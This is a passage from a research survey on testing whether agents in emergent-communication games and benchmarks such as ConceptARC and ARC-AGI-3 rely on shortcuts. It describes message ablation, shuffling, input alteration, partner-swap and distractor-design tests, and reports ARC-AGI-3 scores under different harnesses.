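The audited models are old by 2026 standards, and ConceptARC has been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator for new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and tested newer open-weight models. They gave each of 1,600 puzzles ten test grids, so that a rule that works by luck would have more chances to fail. They did not ask the models to state their rules.

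The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent, so a single right answer is weak evidence that a model has found a rule that works throughout a puzzle. Errors in applying the rule explain part of the difference. A model that always found the rule but misapplied it on one grid in seven would solve all ten about 21 per cent of the time, but it would get 86 per cent of all grids right, whereas Qwen got 63 per cent.

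In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) worked out rules from wrong answers alone. They started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model propose small changes to it. They ran each changed program and kept those that reproduced the solver's wrong grid. The programs they kept explained about half of people's errors on ARC-AGI-1 and between 51 and 63 per cent of the errors of two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

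The method gives some support to the finding about numerical shortcuts. The changes added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in about 5 per cent of human errors and 10 to 16 per cent of the models' errors. But on the puzzles LeGris and colleagues used to compare people and models, programs that fitted every demonstration accounted for only 3 per cent of the explained errors of GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and 7 per cent of Qwen's, far below the 52 per cent for o3's wrong grids.

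The puzzles and models differ, and running a program is a stricter check than reading a rule. The search also stays close to the correct program, so it would probably miss a shortcut based on an entirely different idea.

### Agents that have no words for their rules

None of this transfers easily to agents that invent a code. Networks trained from scratch have no language except the one under investigation. A sender could describe its rule only in its own symbols, and researchers would already have to know what those symbols mean to read the description. They could train another network to translate the messages into English, but it would learn from human labels, so it might translate the message for a picture of a green frog as "frog" when the agents had used only the colour green.

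Pretrained models that play communication games can explain their codes, and researchers can check an explanation by giving it to another player. In the experiments by Carmeli and colleagues, receivers given the vocabulary of GPT-4o's secret languages won most rounds, so the vocabulary must have described the codes well, although these players already knew English.

Recovering a rule from behaviour is also harder in a communication game. LeGris and colleagues start with a correct program, but an invented code has no correct version to start from, because any messages that both agents understand will work. The answers also contain less information. Ten colours can fill even a three-by-three grid in a billion ways, so a rule is unlikely to predict the exact grid by luck. In a game with four candidates, a completely wrong account of the code would still predict the receiver's choice a quarter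 of the time.

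## Tests that alter the inputs, the messages or the players

Researchers can study agents that cannot explain their codes by altering one part of a game, keeping the rest fixed, and observing how the score or the receiver's choices change.

### Removing the messages

The simplest test is to remove the messages and see how much of the score remains. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) did this in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, using a game in which one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The agents take turns sending single symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both get a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit.

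With messages, the agents picked the better tool for a fruit in 96.9 per cent of games. Agents trained without messages did so in 84.8 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent by chance, because some tools are better for most fruits. Messages therefore account for only about 12 of the 47 percentage points above chance.

The comparison needs agents trained without a communication channel. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn against just blanking the messages of trained agents. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data, so the score can drop even if the messages contained nothing useful.

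Removing the channel does not always stop communication either. When Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the agents a memory of earlier turns, the score without messages rose to 88.5 per cent. An agent could, for example, pass its turn only if the first tool had a round end, and its partner could infer from this whether the end was round. Agents cannot signal this way in a game with one message and one choice.

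### Shuffling messages between rounds

Researchers can also collect the sender's messages for all test items and reassign each one to the wrong round. The receiver then gets familiar messages at their usual frequencies, but the messages no longer carry information about the target. If the score falls to the level of agents without messages, the receiver was relying on the messages, whereas a score that barely changes means it was ignoring them.

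Kharitonov and colleagues found that when the receiver in their game with eight-bit numbers could already see all eight bits, the messages still contained a lot of information about the number, but shuffling the messages made almost no difference to the score.

Wrong messages can also lower accuracy. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models that send each other lists of numbers instead of words. On a set of ordinary questions, the receiver was right 72.6 per cent of the time without messages, 80.8 per cent with the correct messages, and 46.8 per cent with messages from other questions. If the channel had helped only by giving the receiver extra computation, messages from other questions would have helped just as much.

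Shuffling the messages shows whether the receiver uses them, but not what they are about. Accuracy would drop to chance whether the sender used real words or a hash of the pixels.

### Messages that correlate with actions but change nothing

Lowe and colleagues separate two conditions for communication. In positive signalling, an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. In positive listening, a message changes what another agent does. They expected signalling to develop only when another agent listens, but found that it can develop when none does.

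Their agents played simple games in which both chose an action at the same time. Each agent had a table of its payoffs for every pair of actions. Both tables had new random numbers in every round, and both agents saw both tables. Before acting, each agent sent one symbol.

The researchers used mutual information to measure how much an agent's symbol revealed about its next action. By this measure, the agents seemed to signal their actions in advance. Random symbols would have scored at most 0.016.

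| Training | Two actions each | Four actions each | Eight actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A random symbol replaces every message before it arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The part that produces symbols stays untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for symbols and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents in the second row never received a real message, yet their symbols matched their actions just as well as in the first row, and their payoffs were about the same.

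The correlation came from the agents' design, in which one network produced both the symbol and the action. To choose well, the network had to sort its inputs by the best action. The symbol came from the same sorted information, so it tended to follow the action even without training. Most of the correlation disappeared when separate networks produced the symbol and the action.

To test for listening directly, Lowe and colleagues propose a measure they call the causal influence of communication:

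1. Keep the game and everything else the listener sees fixed.
2. Give the listener each possible message in turn and record how likely each action becomes.
3. Calculate the mutual information between message and action within this game.
4. Repeat for many games and take the average.

The influence of messages on the listener needs to be calculated within each game. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other picks the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoff tables, so over many random tables each symbol precedes every reply equally often. A correlation across games would therefore be zero, even though the listener uses every message.

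In the original experiment, influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89 per cent of games with two actions and in more than 99 per cent of those with eight. The reported minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols (1.386 for four symbols), although mutual information should have a minimum of zero. This suggests that the calculation added a constant, so only the distance from the minimum is meaningful.

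The listeners had little reason to use the messages, because the payoff tables already showed what the other agent would probably do. A separate network trained to predict that action did about as well without the message as with it.

This exact failure cannot occur in a standard discrimination game, because the sender's only action is to write the message. But a single symbol can still follow an object's colour closely while the receiver uses it for something else or ignores it. Topographic similarity, posdis, bosdis and concept-best-matching would not detect this, because they all compare messages with inputs and so measure only signalling.

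*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls listening a relatively weak requirement and adds a stricter definition that takes into account how many messages an agent responds to differently.

### Changing part of a message

Altering a message one position at a time shows where the receiver finds each piece of information. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* reports this test for two codes from a reconstruction game with two attributes. Both codes use three symbols per message and generalise almost perfectly, but one has a posdis of 0.70 and the other has a posdis of 0.05. The table shows how often the receiver still got each attribute right.

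| Change to the messages | Posdis 0.70: attribute 1 | Posdis 0.70: attribute 2 | Posdis 0.05: attribute 1 | Posdis 0.05: attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle position 1 between messages | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Shuffle position 2 between messages | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Shuffle position 3 between messages | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| Scramble the order within each message | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

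In the code with the higher posdis, the receiver gets attribute 1 mainly from position 3 and attribute 2 mainly from position 2. Position 1 helps when one of the others is ambiguous. In the other code, any change to the message makes the receiver less accurate on both attributes.

Scrambling the order of the symbols makes both codes fail, so this test cannot distinguish between them. It shows only that the receiver relies on symbol order. If a code still worked after scrambling, its receiver would be treating messages as unordered collections of symbols.

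A new symbol can show whether the receiver understands the parts of a message. In the model from *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), one sender names a garment (dress or suit) and another names its colour. The messages are perfectly compositional. After the receiver has learned them, the second sender replaces "red" with a new signal, "rouge".

A receiver that interpreted each signal separately could still infer from "dress and rouge" that the garment is a dress. The receiver in the model loses that information too, because it learned each pair of signals as a single unit. With four equally likely garments, a pair carries two bits. The new signal appears half the time, so this receiver loses one bit on average, whereas one that interpreted the signals separately would lose half a bit. No score calculated from the messages could have detected this fault, because it is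 entirely in the receiver.

The most specific test replaces a symbol with another known one and predicts the result. Suppose researchers believe that "k" means red, "s" means blue and "r" means square:

1. Take the message "k r", which the sender wrote for a red square.
2. Change it to "s r".
3. Show the receiver a red square, a blue square and some other shapes.
4. Count how often it picks the blue square.

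If the code is holistic, "s r" may stand for anything, and the receiver will pick the blue square no more often than the other candidates. But if the altered message never occurs in normal play, a failure may only show that the receiver handles unfamiliar messages poorly. It is therefore safer to test with messages that the sender also uses for other objects.

Correctly predicting the receiver's choice does not rule out that a symbol refers to a low-level feature. If the blue objects are darker than the red ones, "s" could mean "dark" rather than "blue" and the receiver would make the same choice. For this reason, *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which replaces symbols while holding the receiver's situation fixed, claims only a local effect within the game, not a meaning that people would recognise.

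Replacing an entire message is less informative. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, replacing the fact given to the sender changed the receiver's answer in 89.4 per cent of cases and produced the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9 per cent. The second figure equals the receiver's accuracy with ordinary messages, so the channel clearly transmitted the fact. But a sender and receiver that encoded each fact as a hash would also pass this test.

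Researchers have to change the picture to find out whether a symbol means "blue" or "dark". Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message first, and then whatever it seems to describe. If making a red square darker changes the sender's symbol from "k" to "s", the symbol depends on brightness. The noise test is an extreme version of changing the picture, since it removes the objects.

### Hiding part of the question

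Researchers have run a similar test on language benchmarks since 2018. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses. It got about 67 per cent right on one large data set, SNLI, and 53 per cent on another, MultiNLI, where guessing would get about a third right.

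The clues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses, who often added words such as "no" or "nobody" to contradict a premise. The classifier could therefore learn that negation usually meant contradiction. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran this test on ten data sets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and on several of them the classifier did better than always choosing the most common answer.

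Benchmarks with pictures have the same weakness. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models without access to the images correctly answered 66.7 per cent of questions about diagrams in AI2D and 51.2 per cent of questions in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The paper says this happens because the wording sometimes leaves only one plausible answer and because models already know many of the facts.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a model on the text and answers of most test questions, without the pictures, and testing it on the rest. The designers rotate the groups until the model has answered every question. If training raises the score, the questions contain patterns that a developer could exploit.

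This training raised a small model's score by 17.9 percentage points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, two benchmarks that generate questions from templates. It helped little on MMMU, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions there without pictures. This suggests that models answer MMMU questions without pictures mainly by using general knowledge, while knowledge of the test distribution helps on the template benchmarks. Emergent-language benchmarks that draw their pictures with a short program are more like the template benchmarks than like MMMU.

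Newer benchmarks vary widely in how much models depend on the image. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100 per cent without images on a volume task with five answer options and a fixed layout. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, removing the image lowered models' scores on the benchmark's basic questions by 34 to 61 percentage points. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) also includes the reverse test, which removes the question but keeps the image and the answer options.

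A good score on partial input does not prove contamination. Without the pictures, models in *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, averaged 51.5 per cent, about twice the chance rate. The paper attributes this to ordinary exam technique, such as ruling out implausible options. A good score without the pictures also does not prove that a model ignores them when it has them. A poor score does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because the shortcut may be in the picture itself.

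In a discrimination game, the equivalent is a receiver that sees the candidates but gets no message. It should score exactly at chance, but a careless choice of distractors can give the target away. Suppose the target is a large red circle, and the program makes each distractor by changing one attribute:

| Candidate | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | large | red | circle |
| Distractor 1 | small | red | circle |
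| Distractor 2 | large | blue | circle |
| Distractor 3 | large | red | square |

Three of the four candidates are large, three are red and three are circles. Only the target has all three majority values, so a receiver can win every round by choosing the candidate that has them, without reading the message. This flaw is easy to miss because distractors that closely resemble the target seem to make the task hard.

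### New partners

Researchers can also pair a sender from one training run with a receiver from another. The result is easy to misread because codes are conventions, so even two excellent compositional codes will normally be incompatible. For example, "k" may mean red in one run and square in another.

A low score is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts. A high score is suspicious because it means the agents had something in common before they played. They might both contain the same hash function or hand-written parser, or be copies of one pretrained model, as in the experiments with GPT-4o's secret languages. A developer could hide a parser from this test by assigning its symbols at random in every run, so a low score does not rule out prior knowledge.

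In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, the agents learned both roles, so Bouchacourt and Baroni could pair an agent with a copy of itself. The score dropped from about 97 to 67 per cent, which shows that the two partners had each developed their own code. The remaining success probably came from knowing which tools are generally useful rather than from a partial overlap between the codes. Agents without any messages scored higher than 67 per cent, and a classifier trained to identify the fruit and tools from one agent's messages failed on the other's.

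Researchers can also test a code by having new partners learn it. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, researchers kept successful senders fixed and trained new receivers from scratch. In games with three-symbol messages, the code's posdis had a correlation of 0.87 with how fast receivers of the original design learned and 0.80 with how well they handled unseen combinations. For a different type of network, the correlations were only 0.35 and 0.50.

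Slow learning by newcomers is therefore a sign of an arbitrary code, though the newcomers' design may be partly responsible. Fast learning is weaker evidence of meaning, since newcomers could also quickly learn a brightness scale.

In their game about the alien patient, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one of the two language models with a new one after 14 rounds. The new model could see earlier messages and what had happened, but not the discussions in which the players had agreed on their code. Newcomers did better when they saw more of the history, but their results varied a lot. They also already knew English, which would have helped them understand any abbreviations of English words.

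### Players that understand nothing

A benchmark's designers can run some tests before anyone has trained a serious agent. They can enter players that certainly lack the ability in question and see how well they do. In a discrimination game, three such players cost almost nothing:

- A random player gives the chance rate and reveals errors in the scoring.
- A receiver trained without messages shows how much the candidates give away.
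- A pair that sends a hash of the pixels shows how far a code without meaning can get, as in the calculations for *Math Takes Two*.

If one of these simple players scores as well as a trained pair, the score is not evidence that the trained pair has anything the simple player lacks. The trained agents may still have a meaningful code, but researchers will need other evidence to show it.

The ARC Prize Foundation used random players to check that nobody could pass levels of ARC-AGI-3 by luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, each with several levels. The foundation first ran random play for up to 50,000 steps to look for trivial ways to win. In a longer run of 1,000,000 steps, the random player had to fail to beat any level after the tutorial. The foundation ran another million steps across all levels, also looking for crashes and other faults.

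Even a million steps may be too few to show that a level meets the foundation's limit, a success rate of 1 in 10,000. If an attempt takes 100 steps, a million steps allow 10,000 attempts, and a level that nobody beats in 10,000 attempts could still have a success rate of about 3 in 10,000.

The designers therefore also mapped levels as networks of game states connected by possible actions, and used these maps to calculate or limit the chance of a random win. For the first level of one public game, the chance is exactly 1 in 355. That is far above the limit, but the foundation accepts lucky wins on first levels because those levels are meant as tutorials. In a game with five levels, the first counts for only a fifteenth of the score.

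Random play does not measure what a prepared player can do. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves, without understanding any of the games.

### Which test exposes which shortcut

| Shortcut | Test most likely to expose it | Result that points to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The candidates give away the target | Train a receiver without messages | It scores above chance |
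| The receiver relies on what it already sees | Shuffle messages between rounds | The score barely falls |
| A hash of the pixels | Show the receiver a different picture of the same content | The score falls to chance |
| A scale of brightness or dark area | Change that property but keep the objects | The message changes |
| A separate label for every input | Replace one symbol | The receiver's choice does not follow the prediction |
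| Patterns in the test generator | Train a model on part of the input for most test items | It does well on the remaining items |
| A code the agents had before the game | Pair agents from separate runs | They score well above chance |

A hypothetical benchmark shows how the tests work together. The results below are invented, except those that follow from the formula for arbitrary codes.

Each picture contains between one and five copies of an object, such as three cups, and there are 20 kinds of object. The sender writes two symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the receiver chooses among eight candidates. A team reports a score of 94 per cent and says that the first symbol stands for the kind of object and the second for the number of copies.

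**Simple players.** Random choice wins 12.5 per cent of rounds, as expected, but a receiver without messages wins 39 per cent. The designers find that in three rounds out of ten, the program makes each distractor by changing either the object or the number in the target, so the target is the only candidate with both the most common object and the most common number. When they draw all distractors at random instead, the win rate of the receiver without messages falls to chance. They retrain the agents, which now score 91 per cent. A hash pair with 400 possible messages wins 99.1 per cent, so the agents' score does not yet show that their messages describe objects.

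**A different picture.** The receiver now gets a new drawing of the same content, with the cups in other places. The hash pair drops to 12.5 per cent, but the agents still score 90, so they do not depend on exact pixels. A pair that named only the kind of object would score 84 per cent, and one that also gave the number would score 97, so the agents must be transmitting something besides the kind.

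**Altered messages.** Shuffling the messages between rounds reduces the score to chance, so the receiver relies on them. The team then replaces the second symbol in the message for "three cups" with the symbol for five. The receiver picks the five cups in 70 per cent of trials, which seems to confirm the claim about numbers.

**Altered inputs.** The designers draw five small cups with the same total area as two normal ones. The sender's second symbol is usually the one for two, so it gives the total area of the objects, which had always grown with their number.

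One test pairs senders and receivers from separate training runs. These new partners win 55 per cent of rounds, although separate runs should have given the symbols different meanings. The team finds that every run started from the same network, which had already learned to label pictures from the benchmark's generator. When the agents start from random weights, pairs from separate runs fall to chance. Partners that trained together win 71 per cent, less than a pair would win if it could only name the kind of object.

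## Games and test sets designed to make shortcuts fail

Designers can also try to prevent shortcuts, either by changing the game so that agents using a shortcut lose rounds during training or by choosing test items that are hard to prepare for. Bernard and colleagues compared four versions of one discrimination game to find out when agents describe categories instead of individual images. Their images show cubes and spheres. Two images in the same category, such as "large red cube at the top left", still differ in background shade, lighting and the object's exact position and angle.

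The comparison uses two scores. For abstractness, the receiver gets the sender's message, the image the sender saw and another image of the same category. The score is twice the probability the receiver gives to the other image, so it is 1 if the message does not help tell the two apart and 0 if the receiver is sure which one the sender saw. For category communication efficiency, the receiver chooses between another image of the sender's category and an image from a different category. The score is the probability it gives to the correct image, and chance is 0.5.

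Neither score is enough without the other, as four imaginary codes show:

| What the message conveys | Abstractness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| A hash of the pixels | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| A detailed description of this one picture | near 0 | high |
| The category and nothing else | 1 | 1 |

The third code gets high efficiency because pictures of the same category tend to look alike.

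The table below gives the results for trained agents, as medians of 40 runs. In every version there is one distractor.

| What the receiver sees in training | Abstractness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Another image of the sender's category, and a distractor from a different category | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| The sender's own image, and a distractor from a different category | 0.853 | 0.992 |
| The sender's own image, and a random distractor | 0.511 | 0.771 |
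| The same, plus a forged image | 0.594 | 0.768 |

A hash fails in the first version, but abstractness and efficiency can both be high even if the agents cannot tell a cube from a sphere. Messages that gave every feature except shape would score 1 for abstractness and 0.984 for efficiency, by the same calculation as for agents that ignore size. The agents scored almost exactly that, and classifiers had trouble reading the shape from their messages. The different-image game with photographs used the same idea, and its agents could still communicate about noise.

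### Drifting towards categories

In the second version, the receiver saw the same image as the sender, so the agents could have won by describing the background. Bernard and colleagues expected them to do that, and at first they did, quickly learning to identify individual images. But abstractness, which started low, rose gradually over 1,000 epochs, or about 128 million rounds. By the end, the receiver gave the sender's image a probability of 57 per cent and another image of the same category 43 per cent. A researcher who had stopped training early would have concluded that this game produces codes for individual images.

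The game didn't require this change, but the choice of distractors gave the agents a hint, since the two candidates never belonged to the same category. Ben Zion and colleagues' theory explains part of the result, because with such distractors the best codes never use one message for two categories. However, a code that also describes the background is just as good, so the theory doesn't explain why most of that detail disappeared. The reason may be that agents tend to send little more information than they need, as Kharitonov and colleagues found in other games.

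With random distractors, most of the effect disappeared. This is surprising because only about one round in twenty has a distractor from the target's category, and agents that named only the category would still win about 98 per cent of rounds. These agents trained for only 200 epochs, but preliminary runs suggested that more training would change little.

In preliminary experiments, adding random noise to the images made training less reliable and brought no visible benefit. This fits Mihai and Hare's finding that noise alone barely changed what messages conveyed.

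### An adversary that forges images

The first two versions need category labels, which ordinary photographs often lack. Bernard and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a third network that takes the sender's message and generates an image meant to fool the receiver. During training, the receiver has to pick the target over both the random distractor and the adversary's image. If the message mostly describes the background, the adversary can copy that background, and the receiver can no longer use it to identify the target.

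Forgeries made by a small network are easy to recognise by their flaws. The researchers therefore passed the real images through another network that compresses and redraws them, which gives them similar flaws.

Abstractness rose from 0.511 to 0.594 (p ≈ 0.02), with no significant change in efficiency. The forgeries often had the right background, so the agents had probably been using it. Classifiers predicted size and position from the messages more accurately with the adversary, but colour and shape less accurately.

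The receiver's probability for the other image of the category rose only from about 26 to 30 per cent, whereas agents that named only the category would reach 50. The method also depends indirectly on labels, because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest efficiency, and calculating efficiency requires labels. An adversary discourages agents from relying on a feature only if it can forge that feature. One that could draw convincing cubes would make relying on the object as risky as relying on the background, so a better image generator would not necessarily lead to more meaningful messages.

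### Sets of images instead of single ones

Mu and Goodman, in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, made the sender describe a set of targets. In their games with coloured shapes, ten images fit a concept such as "red triangle", "blue" or "red or blue", and ten do not. The receiver decides for each image separately whether it fits, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent. In one version both agents see the same 20 images, and in another each agent gets its own set. They also ran a game with a single target, and repeated all three games with photographs of birds, using species as concepts.

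The table shows accuracy on concepts absent from training. The match between messages and concepts is their mutual information, adjusted so that 0 means a chance-level match and 1 a perfect one.

| Training game | Shapes: accuracy | Shapes: match | Birds: accuracy | Birds: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, same images | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
| Set of targets, same images | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
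| Set of targets, different images | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

Accuracy falls as the messages match the concepts better, so a benchmark that ranked these agents by accuracy would put them in the wrong order. The number of concepts (30 in the single-target game with shapes, 312 in the set games) doesn't explain the difference in match. When agents trained on sets played the single-target game, their messages still matched the concepts far better (0.43 and 0.60) than those of agents trained on that game.

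Mu and Goodman also took the agents trained on single targets and tested them in the set games with shapes. These agents got 56 per cent right when both agents saw the same images and 50 per cent when the images differed.

Describing a set does not by itself rule out an arbitrary code if both agents see the same images. Suppose they share a rule that randomly assigns yes or no to every pairing of a message and an image. The sender can try all 537,824 five-symbol messages and send the one that best matches the correct answers for the 20 images. Each message has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 (1 in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576), so about 40 per cent of rounds would have a perfect message, and nearly all the others would have one with a single error. The average accuracy would be 97 per cent, higher than that of the trained agents.

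The trained agents cannot have relied on anything like this. Those trained with shared shapes still scored 90 per cent when each agent had its own images, whereas the arbitrary code would fall to 50 per cent. Larger sets also make the trick impractical, since with 40 images a message would fit by chance only once in a trillion tries. Mu and Goodman found that adding more targets raised topographic similarity in both versions of the set game.

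Set games don't rule out holistic codes, because a separate fixed label for every concept would give a perfect match. To look for reusable parts, the researchers trained a small network to combine the messages for two concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into a message for both. They then gave receivers the network's messages for combinations it had not been trained on. For the agents in the last row of the table, receivers got 70 per cent right with the network's messages, 84 per cent with the sender's own and 56 per cent with the message for the most similar concept.

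The code therefore had some regular structure, but not always the kind people would expect. In one example, the message for "green triangle" contained symbols from the message for "green" but none from the message for "triangle".

### A different copy for each agent

To choose sets of targets, someone must decide which images belong together. Dessì and colleagues avoided this by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring each agent's copy of the target during training. Agents trained this way failed the noise test, as they should. The method can also use any collection of photographs, without labels.

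The agents could also talk about unfamiliar things. On photographs from 80 new categories, such as eucalyptus and drawer, agents with separate visual networks won 72 per cent of rounds, compared with 81.5 per cent on familiar categories. The most common symbols stood for groups such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and objects that glow in the dark.

The last of these groups shows that agents can still use any simple property that survives cropping, recolouring and blurring, such as a bright spot on a dark background. Each message is a single symbol, so this game cannot produce a compositional code. Because the distractors are random, agents that named only the target's category, out of 1,000, would win about 94 per cent of rounds.

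The alterations may matter more than the communication. Dessì and colleagues compared their agents with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image without sending any messages. When they sorted SimCLR's features into 2,048 clusters, these matched the object categories as well as the agents' symbols did (0.59 for SimCLR and 0.58 for the agents, where 1 is a perfect match). The result is good evidence that the alterations help networks form categories, but it doesn't show that a need to communicate leads agents to form them.

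### Near-identical distractors

Similar candidates prevent agents from winning with a rough impression of the whole image. Keresztury and Bruni used candidates that differed in how their characters were arranged, and gave the receiver an altered copy of the target. This setup blocks an exact hash and a code for overall brightness, but not a description of the layout that omits which characters are present. Similar candidates can also reveal the target to a receiver that gets no messages, as in the example of the large red circle.

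### Learning words before phrases

In *CTD*, posted in January 2026, Carmeli and colleagues try to get agents to learn single concepts before they combine them. The method, composition through decomposition, has two steps:

1. The sender sees several objects that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and sends one word. The words come from a codebook, a list of vectors that the agents adjust during training.
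2. The sender describes objects that combine several concepts by sending the codebook entries closest to its representation of them.

The objects in the first step share only one property, so a word for anything else is of little use. The table compares agents that went through both steps with agents that did only the second. The match is the concept-best-matching score.

| Data | Second step only: accuracy | Second step only: match | Both steps: accuracy | Both steps: match |
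|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 0.25 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 26% | 0.47 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 0.58 | 81% | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98% | 0.17 | 95% | 0.17 |

The last row is a control that presents the same kind of information as the attribute lists, but as QR codes, which do not show the attributes separately. The agents were almost always right, yet their words did not correspond to the attributes. Their messages as a whole still matched the phrases almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 on the measure Mu and Goodman used, so that measure cannot distinguish a compositional code from a holistic one.

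Some agents could combine words without any practice at the second step. They got every attribute list right and 81 per cent of the coloured shapes. The match was 1.00 in both cases, so accuracy on the shapes made the code look worse than it was. When the first step used only one target instead of several, the compositionality scores dropped to nearly random.

The method works against image-specific codes but relies heavily on prior knowledge. Labels determine which objects appear together, so the researchers choose the concepts. They also match the number of words to the number of concepts, and the length of each message to the length of the phrase. Carmeli and colleagues list the labels and the fixed length among the method's limitations. Their results show that networks can learn to combine words, but the agents did not have to work out which words would be useful. Results on ordinary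 photographs were also less convincing.

Designers can also change how the agents learn instead of changing the game. *Emergent Communication* (2022) reports that agents trained on small sets of photographs did better on new photographs when the researchers limited how far the receiver adapted to the sender. The limit makes it harder for the receiver to memorise messages for particular training images, but it wouldn't stop the agents from using a hash, which works on any image.

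### New games for ARC-AGI-3

None of these designs prevents developers from preparing their agents for the test. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to make such preparation less useful. It has 135 games, each on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. The games avoid text, numbers and familiar symbols, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

The designers checked that random play does not win and compared the games with one another. They did not count two games as distinct if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate programs have 400 and 300 lines, a joint program of 350 lines or fewer means that the games are probably too similar.

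This test is very lenient. Any program that solves both games also solves the first, so if the shortest program for the first game has 400 lines, no joint program can have 350. If every program were as short as possible, two games would fail only if a shortest program for one also solved the other. Real programs are longer than necessary, so a few more pairs may fail, but the test mainly finds near-duplicates.

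ARC-AGI-3's private games are a stronger safeguard because they mostly use different rules from the public ones. After its experience with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that private test sets must come from a different distribution than public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, and half are for the contest.

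ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning contestant found the public games an unreliable guide to the leaderboard score, which is what the designers wanted. But the private games are also harder, even for people, so a lower score on them does not show how much a system overfitted to the public ones.

Emergent-language benchmarks could copy this separation between public and private versions. For example, a public version of *Math Takes Two* could use counts and grids, and a private version could use relations such as "inside" or "between". A parser written for the public generator would then fail on the private version.

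The scoring penalises trial and error. For each level a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. In a preview contest in 2025, the winner scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games with a small network that learned which actions changed the picture and used this to guide its search.

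### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A model would score about the same if, in one game out of every 13, it finished only the first of five levels, as efficiently as the human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same kind of conditions and 99.9 per cent under others, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

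The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that show the model each picture, pass on its moves and determine what it can remember. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
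|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. With the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

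*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software vendor Strands Agents, compares that result for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official score of 30.16 per cent. In the vendor's test, the model could write and run its own programs, and it played 25 games, the same number as in the public set. If these were the public games, the two scores are not comparable. The foundation does not count results on the public set.

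### What the rise and the gap leave open

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent could come from better exploration and planning, from practice on similar games, or from both. The foundation calls the second possibility domain-specific overfitting. It tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect what companies use for training. The official scores also come from the semi-private games, which could leak. The foundation considers that risk small, and testing on the fully private games would reduce it further.

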